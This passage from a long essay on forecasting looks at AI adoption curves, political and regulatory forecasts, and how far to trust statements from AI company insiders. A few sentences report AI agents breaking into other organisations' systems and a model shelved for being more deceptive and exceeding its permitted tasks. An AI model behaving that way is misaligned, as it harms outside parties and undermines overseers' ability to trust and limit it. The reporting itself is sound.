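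The simplest explanation for ChatGPT's faster uptake is cost. A family that wanted a computer in 1985 had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in 1996 needed a modem and a contract with a provider. ChatGPT was free, required no technical skill, and ran in a browser on devices people already owned. Users' friends could also try it on the spot, which probably made imitation faster. A forecaster could have listed these advantages in 2022, but estimating the size of their effect would have been harder, because most of the products in the Bass literature were things people had to buy.

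### Why early data can't fix the size of the market

A forecaster with a few years of data might hope to estimate p, q and m by fitting the curve. The trouble is that markets of very different sizes can look the same at first. Here are two invented ones:

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| m | 100 million | 200 million |
| p | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| q | 0.38 | 0.365 |
| Adopters after 1 year | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
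| Adopters after 3 years | 15.0 million | 15.5 million |
| Adopters after 10 years | 81 million | 127 million |
| Peak | 6.2 years | 8.4 years |

After three years, markets A and B differ by half a million adopters, which is less than the error in most sales figures. Early growth depends mainly on p × m and q − p, which are the same in both markets. The limit on a market's size becomes noticeable only after a large share of the market has adopted.

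Fitted curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that, across many studies, the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted by the last date in the data, and the estimate of q tends to fall as later data come in. Forecasters can't correct for this simply by raising every ceiling, because *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) found that the drift can go the opposite way when the adoption curve is skewed in a different direction.

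ChatGPT shows how this could mislead someone. It gained the most users per month between March and October 2025, and had about 650 million weekly users midway through that period. In the Bass model, sales peak when just under half the market has adopted, so the ceiling would be around 1.3 or 1.4 billion. But the slowdown might have come from rivals, which news reports blamed for the missed target. If so, the total number of chatbot users could keep growing quickly while ChatGPT's share of them fell.

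Weekly users are also the wrong thing to put in the Bass model, which counts first purchases. Someone who has bought a refrigerator stays counted, but a weekly user can leave. If a service has a billion weekly users and loses 2% of them each month, it has to gain 20 million a month to stay level, and gaining 40 million increases the total by only 20 million. If the loss fell to 1%, the same 40 million would increase it by 30 million. Growth can therefore speed up or slow down by half without any change in how many people try the product.

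A product's incubation time, the time it takes to get from development to launch, is known before it has any sales. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household products with longer incubation times had a lower p and later peaks, and that using incubation time improved forecasts made early in a product's life. A chatbot's incubation time, like the economists' adoption lags, would depend on the starting date, which could be OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 or research done decades earlier.

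### What a survey of users measures

Surveys can count people across all products, whereas a company's figures count only its own accounts. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied the wording of questions that American government surveys had asked about computers since 1984, so that they could compare adoption of each technology the same number of years after its introduction. They dated personal computers from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022.

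About 20% of working-age Americans used a computer three years after the IBM PC came out, and 70% did after 22 years. The internet reached 60% after seven years. Generative AI reached 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after about three and a half years, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series by the same economists. The share rose by 3.9 points that quarter, the largest rise since the series began in 2024, so there is no sign that Americans as a group are near the ceiling.

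Generative AI's early lead over the computer came almost entirely from use outside work. In 2024, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used computers at work in 1984. Outside work, 34% of adults used generative AI, compared with 5% for computers. The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. Bick and his colleagues say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

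The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put overall use in late 2024 at nearly 40% and concluded that adoption at work had been as fast as that of the personal computer. The newest edition (2026) puts overall use in late 2024 at 45% and concludes that adoption at work was faster. A forecast that adoption would reach 43% by the end of 2024 would be too high according to the working paper and too low according to the newest edition.

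Other surveys give a wider range of estimates. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week in May 2026, a larger share than Bick and his colleagues found using generative AI at all. This may be partly because SSRS asked about named platforms, including Meta AI, which is built into Facebook and WhatsApp and which some people may not think of as something they "use". The numbers are lower outside the United States. ITIF (2026) reports that 36.8% of people in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, used generative AI in 2025. Over 75% of students did, but only 14% of people aged 55 to 75.

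### From trying to relying

"Using AI" can mean that someone tried it, comes back every week, pays for it or would struggle without it. Each gives a different number:

| What counts | Share | Among whom |
|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI at all | 62% | Americans aged 18–64, spring 2026 |
| Used it outside work last week | 48% | The same |
| Uses it every day | About 15% | The same |
| Pays for ChatGPT | About 6% | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, 2026 |

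The second figure is from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*, a companion series. The third combines the 62% with Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which reports that only a quarter of users use these tools daily. The last is from OpenAI, which claimed more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users.

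The share of ChatGPT users who pay is hard to extrapolate. In Epoch's figures it fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025, but it has since recovered. The number of subscribers also matters less than it once did to whether ChatGPT stays free, because advertising now pays for part of the free service. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts advertising revenue at $1 billion a year.

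Reliance is the hardest to measure, and for many forecasts it is what the client wants to know. Bick and his colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which tasks they do and which of those tasks AI regularly helps with (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Equitable Growth, 2026). In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them.

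Rankings of jobs by how useful AI could be in them explain about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, and they are far off for some. One ranking implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but 16.8% do, perhaps because of privacy rules and the harm mistakes could do. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the predicted share. The rankings are poor at predicting which individuals adopt AI, and so are age, education and sex. Experience is a better predictor, since people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This could be because people learn to rely on it, or because those who didn't find it useful stopped.

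### When people take a machine's advice

Psychologists have directly tested whether people take advice from a machine. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen some of its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

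Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

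These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and they could blend its advice with their own view, whereas Dietvorst's had to hand over the decision. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. This fits what has happened with chatbots, which have kept gaining users despite visible mistakes, since users can ignore or edit a bad answer. It also suggests that people will resist AI more where it has the final word. A caller whose billing dispute was mishandled by an AI last month may ask for a person this time, even if the AI now settles more disputes correctly than the staff do.

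People may use a technology they don't trust. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. So a poll showing low trust is weak evidence that people won't use a technology.

AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, may work differently, because people use them for the conversation itself. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children and media, 72% of teenagers had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month, yet half didn't trust the information it gave them. In a four-week trial the same year by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this isn't good evidence of harm. The dependence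 matters more to a forecaster, because people who feel attached to a product may be slow to leave it. The products have changed since both studies.

### Dividing the forecast among three kinds of specialist

Marketing scientists are the people to ask about the overall shape of adoption and which past products make a fair comparison. They should give a range for m, the ceiling on the number of users, and justify each end with evidence other than the fitted curve, such as the number of people online in the countries where the product is sold. If the product is less than about three years old and the estimated ceiling is only a little above the current number of users, the client should assume that the ceiling is an artifact of the curve fit.

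Psychologists can improve forecasts of which tasks people will hand over to a machine, especially after people have seen it fail, but they can help little with forecasting when. Their experiments last minutes and mostly test reactions to simple statistical models. If a psychologist says that patients will reject an AI doctor, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the patients in the study could overrule it or get a second opinion.

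Unlike outsiders, product teams know how many of the people who signed up in March were still using the product in June, and which features the company will release next. They are therefore the best source for forecasts of the next few months, when the rate at which users leave can matter as much as the rate at which they join. The same access helped little in the 2022 bet, which was made before launch, when there were no users to watch. A client whose product hasn't launched would learn more by giving it to a few thousand people for a month and counting how many come back than by asking its product team.

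## Forecasting laws, politics and international rivalry

A government can ban a product, subsidise it or keep the chips it runs on from reaching a rival country, regardless of demand. A technology's developers see these choices coming early, and politicians often ask them what to expect. Developers have usually been better at identifying the problem governments would face than at predicting how governments would respond.

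### The Franck Report, June 1945

*The Franck Report* (1945) was a secret paper on the politics of nuclear weapons by seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck. Franck, Hughes and colleagues predicted that without an international agreement an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the report to a briefing on 2 June 1945, nine days before it was finished, when Arthur Compton told his staff at the laboratory what the government's advisers were thinking about the bomb.

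The Soviet Union tested its bomb just over four years after Hiroshima, so the forecast by Franck's group was one of the best anyone made. The group also recognized the flaw in the argument that misled General Groves. They wrote that a monopoly on known uranium offered little safety because the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, was very unlikely to lack large deposits of its own.

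Their forecasts of how people and governments would behave were worse. They were "certain" that Americans, once they understood the bomb, would support every attempt to make its use impossible. That August, Gallup found that 85% approved of its use on Japanese cities. They also thought an arms race was likely to lead to war, because a rival afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They believed the only effective protection without an agreement was to scatter America's cities and industry. The United States did not scatter its cities, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though that may be partly luck.

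The report called international control a difficult problem but a "soluble" one, given mutual trust. In 1946 the United States proposed a plan for it to the United Nations. The plan failed because the Americans wanted inspections before they surrendered their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs surrendered first. A treaty followed in 1968, but it let five countries keep their weapons. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment 60 years after the report, thought the problems of control still "linger unresolved".

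The forecast that the problem could be solved was conditional, and the condition never held. Franck's group said they did not presume to speak with authority on policy, and asked that statesmen and international lawyers study the question. They could forecast the arms race mostly from physics and geology, but to forecast an agreement they would have needed to know what Stalin and Truman would accept.

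### The ungovernable internet

On 8 February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a songwriter and co-founder of an online civil liberties group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the world's governments that they had no methods of enforcement "we have true reason to fear". The programmer John Gilmore had made a technical version of this argument in 1993, saying that the net treats censorship as damage and routes around it.

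A week before Barlow's declaration, China had issued rules requiring all international traffic to pass through state-approved gateways, and it later built its filtering system on those gateways. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and within months the company banned such items from its auctions altogether. Gilmore was right about how data packets travel, but governments can pressure the companies that own the cables and firms with offices and bank accounts in their countries.

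Politicians could be just as wrong about the internet. Bill Clinton said in 2000 that China's attempt to control it was like trying to nail jelly to a wall. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had studied how the software worked, made one of the best forecasts. In *Code* (1999), he argued that governments could make the internet easier to regulate by getting companies to redesign it.

### Encryption exports

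In the same decade, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. Cryptographers predicted that the controls would fail because anyone abroad could write or copy the software. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after he released it in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which scrambled phone calls but let officials obtain the keys, and hardly anyone bought it. In January 2000 the government lifted most export controls on encryption.

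The cryptographers were right about the direction of policy, but the change took nearly nine years from PGP's release, and in the meantime American companies shipped weakened products abroad. Some made much bolder predictions. The former Intel physicist Timothy May wrote in his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* that encryption would completely change governments' ability to tax and to control economic life, but tax offices have continued to function.

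A builder's claim that a rule can't work therefore raises a technical question, whether people can get round it, and a political one, how long a government will keep it even if they can and what it will try next. The cryptographers answered the technical question well. The encryption case is a poor precedent for export controls on AI chips, which are harder to evade than controls on software because nobody can copy a chip over the internet.

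### Dated predictions about AI

Few forecasts about AI policy come with a date, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, made some in a 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Collier (2026) went through them with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had predicted that American restrictions on chips for China would come in 2024, but they came in October 2022. He had also expected AI propaganda and censorship to drive liberals and conservatives onto separate technology by 2026, and he agrees that he basically missed this. One reason he offers is that he had assumed technology companies would keep favouring the left, but several changed sides or declared themselves neutral.

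Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the American government would start its own project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves that forecast undecided because the deadline hasn't passed, and marks as wrong his forecast that freely downloadable models would fade. The scorecard is one person's work, drafted with an AI's help, but it states in advance what would change each verdict. The second forecast matters politically because a government project to guard the best model achieves less if a foreign rival can download one only a few months behind it.

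The most detailed political forecast is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In the story, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and the US Defense Department quietly starts contracting with OpenBrain late in the year. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, adds that the American government "wakes up" in early 2027 and pulls AI companies into a position similar to that of defence contractors.

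| Forecast | Predicted date | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American chip restrictions on China (Kokotajlo) | 2024 | October 2022 |
| Liberals and conservatives on separate technology (Kokotajlo) | By 2026 | Did not happen |
| US government project to build AGI (Aschenbrenner) | 2027 or 2028 | None so far |
| China starts merging its AI research (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
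| Defense Department contracts with the leading company (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | OpenAI won a contract in June 2025 |
| Protest of 10,000 against AI in Washington (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | Due by 31 December; needs checking |
| Washington takes AI companies in hand (*AI 2027*) | Early 2027 | Began in 2026, mostly through voluntary measures |

The forecast about China is the hardest to score, because a government could pool research in secret. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* called the evidence that China would "wake up" by mid-2026 ambiguous. However, Xiaomi and DeepSeek were releasing competing models in September 2026, which would be surprising if their best researchers were merging into one group.

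*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an outside scoring on a little-known website, gives the last row the verdict "Earlier but weaker", which seems right. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes as four layers of internal controls and audits with no formal means of enforcement. The story did anticipate the reluctance behind these measures, since its President also decides against nationalising anything, on the advice of technology executives.

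AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. This does not help assess the scenario's political forecasts, because its passages on 2025 contain almost no politics. By late November the group's list of posts showed no grading for 2026. Alexander has since claimed, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that the scenario predicted "something like the fight over Fable", Anthropic's model, but that claim is too vague to score.

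The authors called their forecast for 2025 and 2026 better grounded than the rest because it extended trends in compute and test scores. No such trend exists for a Chinese leader's change of mind. In Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the co-author Eli Lifland says that on government involvement they wrote what they thought most likely overall and guessed the details. He also points out a weakness in any story built from the likeliest step each month. If a shocking event has a 3% chance every month, the story will always leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is

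1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

Politics depends on such shocks more than computing does, so a scenario that reads smoothly probably contains too few of them.

### Promises, threats and timetables

Executives' statements about regulation are often threats or promises, and they make poor forecasts. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might have to leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and made them liable for serious harm, would drive engineers out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so that warning was never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report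 serious incidents, and the big laboratories are still in San Francisco.

Officials are no more reliable about their own timetables. In July 2025, after European companies had asked for a delay to the AI Act, a spokesman for the European Commission said there would be no pause. That November the Commission proposed one. According to National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties would have applied six days later. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies needed were already running late, which gave specialists a better clue than the spokesman's statement.

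Companies' pledges can change as easily. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless halted some of their training that summer, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so a forecast that ruled out pauses because of the dropped promise would have been wrong within months.

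The accord's new dates are also targets. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report of 3 December, says the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, while their boards "will aim" to have a committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. A forecaster should give the auditor deadline a higher probability of being met than the review deadline, and should ask who will confirm that either was met.

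### Tetlock's study of political experts

The main reason for caution about leaving these forecasts to political specialists is a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They made about 28,000 forecasts, which come to about 82,000 probabilities because most questions had three possible answers: about the same, more of something, or less of it. The subjects included elections, economic growth, wars and whether countries would hold together.

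On average, the experts were less accurate than someone who gave each of the three answers the same probability. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent rate of change would continue, were much more accurate than the experts. Specialists on a country did hardly better than experts from other fields who followed the news. Tetlock found that people who drew on many ideas and revised them often, whom he called foxes, did better than hedgehogs, who explained everything by one big idea. The experts whom journalists quoted most tended to do worse.

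Tetlock's results are a good reason to ignore a famous commentator's view of US–China rivalry in 2035. But many of his questions were about whole countries years ahead, so the results don't justify ignoring a legislative aide in Sacramento who predicts whether a bill will leave committee by June.

### What political specialists add

These specialists know, first of all, the base rates. Only one or two in every hundred bills introduced in a recent US Congress became law, so forecasters should start with a very low probability that any new federal AI bill will become law. California's governor, by contrast, signs most of the bills that reach him. In 2024, Newsom vetoed about 16% of them.

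An analyst who used only that figure would have given SB 1047 an 84% chance of becoming law and earned a terrible Brier score of 0.71. A specialist in Sacramento politics would have noticed that leading Democrats in Congress opposed the bill and that Newsom had publicly expressed concern, two weeks before his deadline, about its effect on the industry. Those are reasons to forecast a probability well below the base rate, and only someone who follows the governor would know how far below.

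Specialists can also list the veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a measure. A federal bill has to get through committees and both chambers, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes. Shakeel Hashim reasoned this way in mid-2026 in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expecting a federal AI bill called GAAIA to stall because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections and the Republican leadership was doubtful too. Neither reason is about AI. At the end of October, Baker Botts still described the administration as having repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation.

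Official deadlines also help forecasters estimate when governments will act. Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to act on SB 1047, and he vetoed it on the 29th. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which is 1 February 2027 if counted from its announcement on 4 October. Binding federal rules are less likely before that date than soon after it, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was already weighing them in September.

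Specialists' forecasts are least reliable where one person can decide quickly. In 2025 the American government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July, and in December Trump said China could buy a more powerful chip. It was easy to forecast that controls would exist, but forecasting which chips they would cover in a given month was close to guesswork, and a client who needs that kind of forecast should plan for several outcomes.

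### Why politics can't be forecast last

Forecasts of AI technology and forecasts of its regulation depend on each other. News about AI changes policy. Crowell & Moring think the June order was a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models, and the accord that followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents calls for companies to stop their models from hacking. Policy also affects when capabilities arrive, or when the public gets them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected automated coding to arrive later than the *AI 2027* team did, partly because it expected governments to intervene.

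Suppose a researcher expects some capability in 24 months under present rules. A political specialist thinks a binding law would add 12 months, and gives it a 10% chance if nothing dramatic happens but 40% after a serious incident. A security specialist puts the chance of such an incident at 50%. Then

chance of a law = (0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 25%  
average delay = 25% × 12 months = 3 months

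If the researcher now decides that AI is improving faster and the date is 18 months away, the other two answers are out of date. More capable systems may raise the chance of an incident to 70%, which would raise the chance of a law to 31%. (All the figures are invented.) Asking each specialist only once, in order, would miss these changes.

*AI 2027* imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the team's grading of its forecast puts the real lead at zero to two months. Under Anthropic's new policy, a small lead makes a voluntary pause less likely, so political forecasts should include researchers' views of who is ahead.

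Published forecasts can affect the events they predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and that its authors now propose delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until 2040. If governments took that advice, the original forecast would look wrong partly because people had believed it.

Forecasters can work in steps of about six months. The researcher says what systems will probably do by the middle of 2027, the security specialist says what might go wrong with them, and the political specialist says how each government would respond to both. The researcher then bases the next six-month forecast on that response instead of on today's rules. At each step the political specialist should give two probabilities, one for a quiet half-year and one for a half-year with a serious incident, because the second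 usually affects the forecast dates more.

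## Weighing what people inside AI companies know

Political forecasts about AI depend partly on how far ahead one company is, and the companies' staff know that best. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts, company leaders have the best view of next-generation systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but they have also been too optimistic. How much weight an insider's view deserves depends on the subject and on how soon everyone else will know what the insider knows.

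### What stays secret, and for how long

Staff at an AI company have private information, including the results of unreleased models, the compute the company has ordered, its release plans, and how much of its research AI already does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) dates to 4 June, contain enough dates to estimate how long some of this information stays private.

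| What insiders know | Dated case | Gap | Working estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of unreleased models | OpenAI was experimenting with Astra by 20 July 2026 and began the public rollout on 3 September | At least 6 weeks | 2 to 4 months |
| Compute on order | OpenAI announced a large order from AMD in October 2025, with the first chips due in the second half of 2026 | Public 9 to 15 months before delivery | Weeks for the size of an order, longer for how the company uses it |
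| Release plans | The press reported OpenAI's October target for GPT-6.1 Astra when the company cancelled it, on 28 September 2026 | Unknown | 1 to 3 months |
| Share of research done by AI | Anthropic polled staff in March 2026 and published in June; OpenAI published mid-August figures on 6 September | 3 weeks to 3 months | 1 to 3 months |

The estimates are judgments based on a handful of cases. Good news tends to come out sooner than bad news. OpenAI published test scores for its o3 model in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. In July 2025, days after the International Mathematical Olympiad, it announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard there. The bad results for GPT-6.1 Astra came out when the company dropped the release. So an employee who says the next model is impressive may add little, while one who says a promising training method has stopped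 working may know something outsiders won't learn for months.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a company's total compute from its chip orders, but little about how the company uses that compute. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber abilities. Over the next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. An outsider who knew about the restrictions might have concluded that OpenAI's training had slowed sharply. But reinforcement learning compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of all reinforcement learning compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

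Seeing a model a few months early helps most with short-term forecasts. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, someone with three months' early access has seen a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the best public one. That could settle a question about next spring's test scores. For a question about 2030, three months matter much less than which trend will hold. Insiders also have to guess at that, though they may know sooner whether gains from the latest method are slowing.

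### Three kinds of statement

Someone inside an AI company can report a present fact, announce a plan the company controls, or forecast what will happen outside the company. They may do all three in one interview, with equal confidence.

| Date | Statement | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Forecast | Missed, even at Anthropic |
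| April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: AI may do half the development on one project within a year | Part plan, part forecast | No published figure |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: an "intern-level" AI researcher by September 2026 | Plan | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic: "pretty much 100%" of the company's code is AI-generated | Present fact | Official figure for May was "more than 80%" |
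| For early 2026 | Anthropic plans for tenfold growth a year | Forecast | About 80-fold, annualised |
| For October 2026 | OpenAI will release GPT-6.1 Astra | Plan | Shelved |

### How much of the code AI writes

Amodei made his prediction at a Council on Foreign Relations event, and added that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code. He didn't say whose code. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean everyone's code, which would make it a forecast about thousands of other firms. Later that year ITPro, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, judged it nowhere near true of the industry.

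The AI safety organisation Redwood Research interpreted the forecast more leniently, as applying only to Anthropic. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written seven months after the forecast, estimates that AI was writing about 50% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The estimate is based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood interpreted "three to six months" as a probability of about 65% within six months. A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

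Anthropic's reports about the present were also inconsistent. In September 2025 Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff asked. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, put the figure at nearly 100%. Four months later, the official count was "more than 80%" of merged code. These discrepancies support Redwood's argument that precise claims in a company's formal documents deserve more trust than its chief executive's off-the-cuff remarks.

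Another figure in the same document provides a check on the official one. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when AI wrote almost none of it. If people were typing no more than before, Claude must have written at least seven-eighths of the new total, or 87.5%. The comparison is rough, because one figure describes a typical engineer and the other the whole codebase. Together they suggest that Anthropic took more than a year after Amodei's forecast, rather than six months, to come close to 90%.

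Measurements of productivity are also better evidence than people's impressions of it. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that the unreleased model they were using let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

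### Plans a company can carry out or cancel

A company can often make its own plan come true, and it may also decide what counts as success. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported Altman's goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

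Yet in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for this, but anyone who expected an intern to work alone for three days would have judged the goal missed. OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that measures how much work staff hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A client who plans around the 2028 goal should find out now what result would count as failure.

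OpenAI also controlled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and could cancel it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at finishing difficult work. An employee who told a friend in early September that the release was set for October would have described the plan correctly. To forecast whether the release would happen on schedule, the friend would also have needed to know which tests remained and how often models fail them.

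### Insiders' forecasts of everyone else

AI companies can badly misjudge demand even though they have usage data that no outsider can see. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. With compounding, that is growth of 3.0 times in the quarter, against a planned 1.8 times, so by the end of March Anthropic had about 1.7 times the business it had planned for. OpenAI, by contrast, overestimated growth when it set its goal of a billion ChatGPT users.

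Zuckerberg could tell Meta's engineers to use AI agents, but he couldn't control how well the agents worked. *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he predicted AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year. In July 2026 he reportedly said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected, though this remark needs checking against a transcript. Company leaders gain when people believe AI is moving fast. Anthropic, for example, published its June figures while Fortune was reporting its preparations to go public. An admission of slow progress like Zuckerberg's therefore deserves more weight than a claim of fast progress.

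In January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering. The twelve months end in January 2027, but he again didn't say how to measure it, so people will probably disagree about whether he was right.

### Analysts with secrets and outsiders without them

The best-known test of whether private information improves forecasts comes from intelligence work. In 2010 the American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. People in such a market trade options that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for an option that pays a dollar implies a 60% chance. Analysts traded for points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the market before its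 funding ended in 2020. For part of that period the agencies also funded a forecasting tournament among outside teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it.

Seth Goldstein and three colleagues compared the two groups in an unpublished 2015 paper, using 139 questions that both had answered between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method had 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. (The project generally used Brier's original formula, so these numbers should be compared only with each other.)

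The best method did much more than average the outsiders' answers. It took their latest forecasts and gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychological test results. Then it pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The reason for this last step is that if several people each have a different piece of evidence pointing the same way, their average will be too cautious. A common formula for the adjustment is

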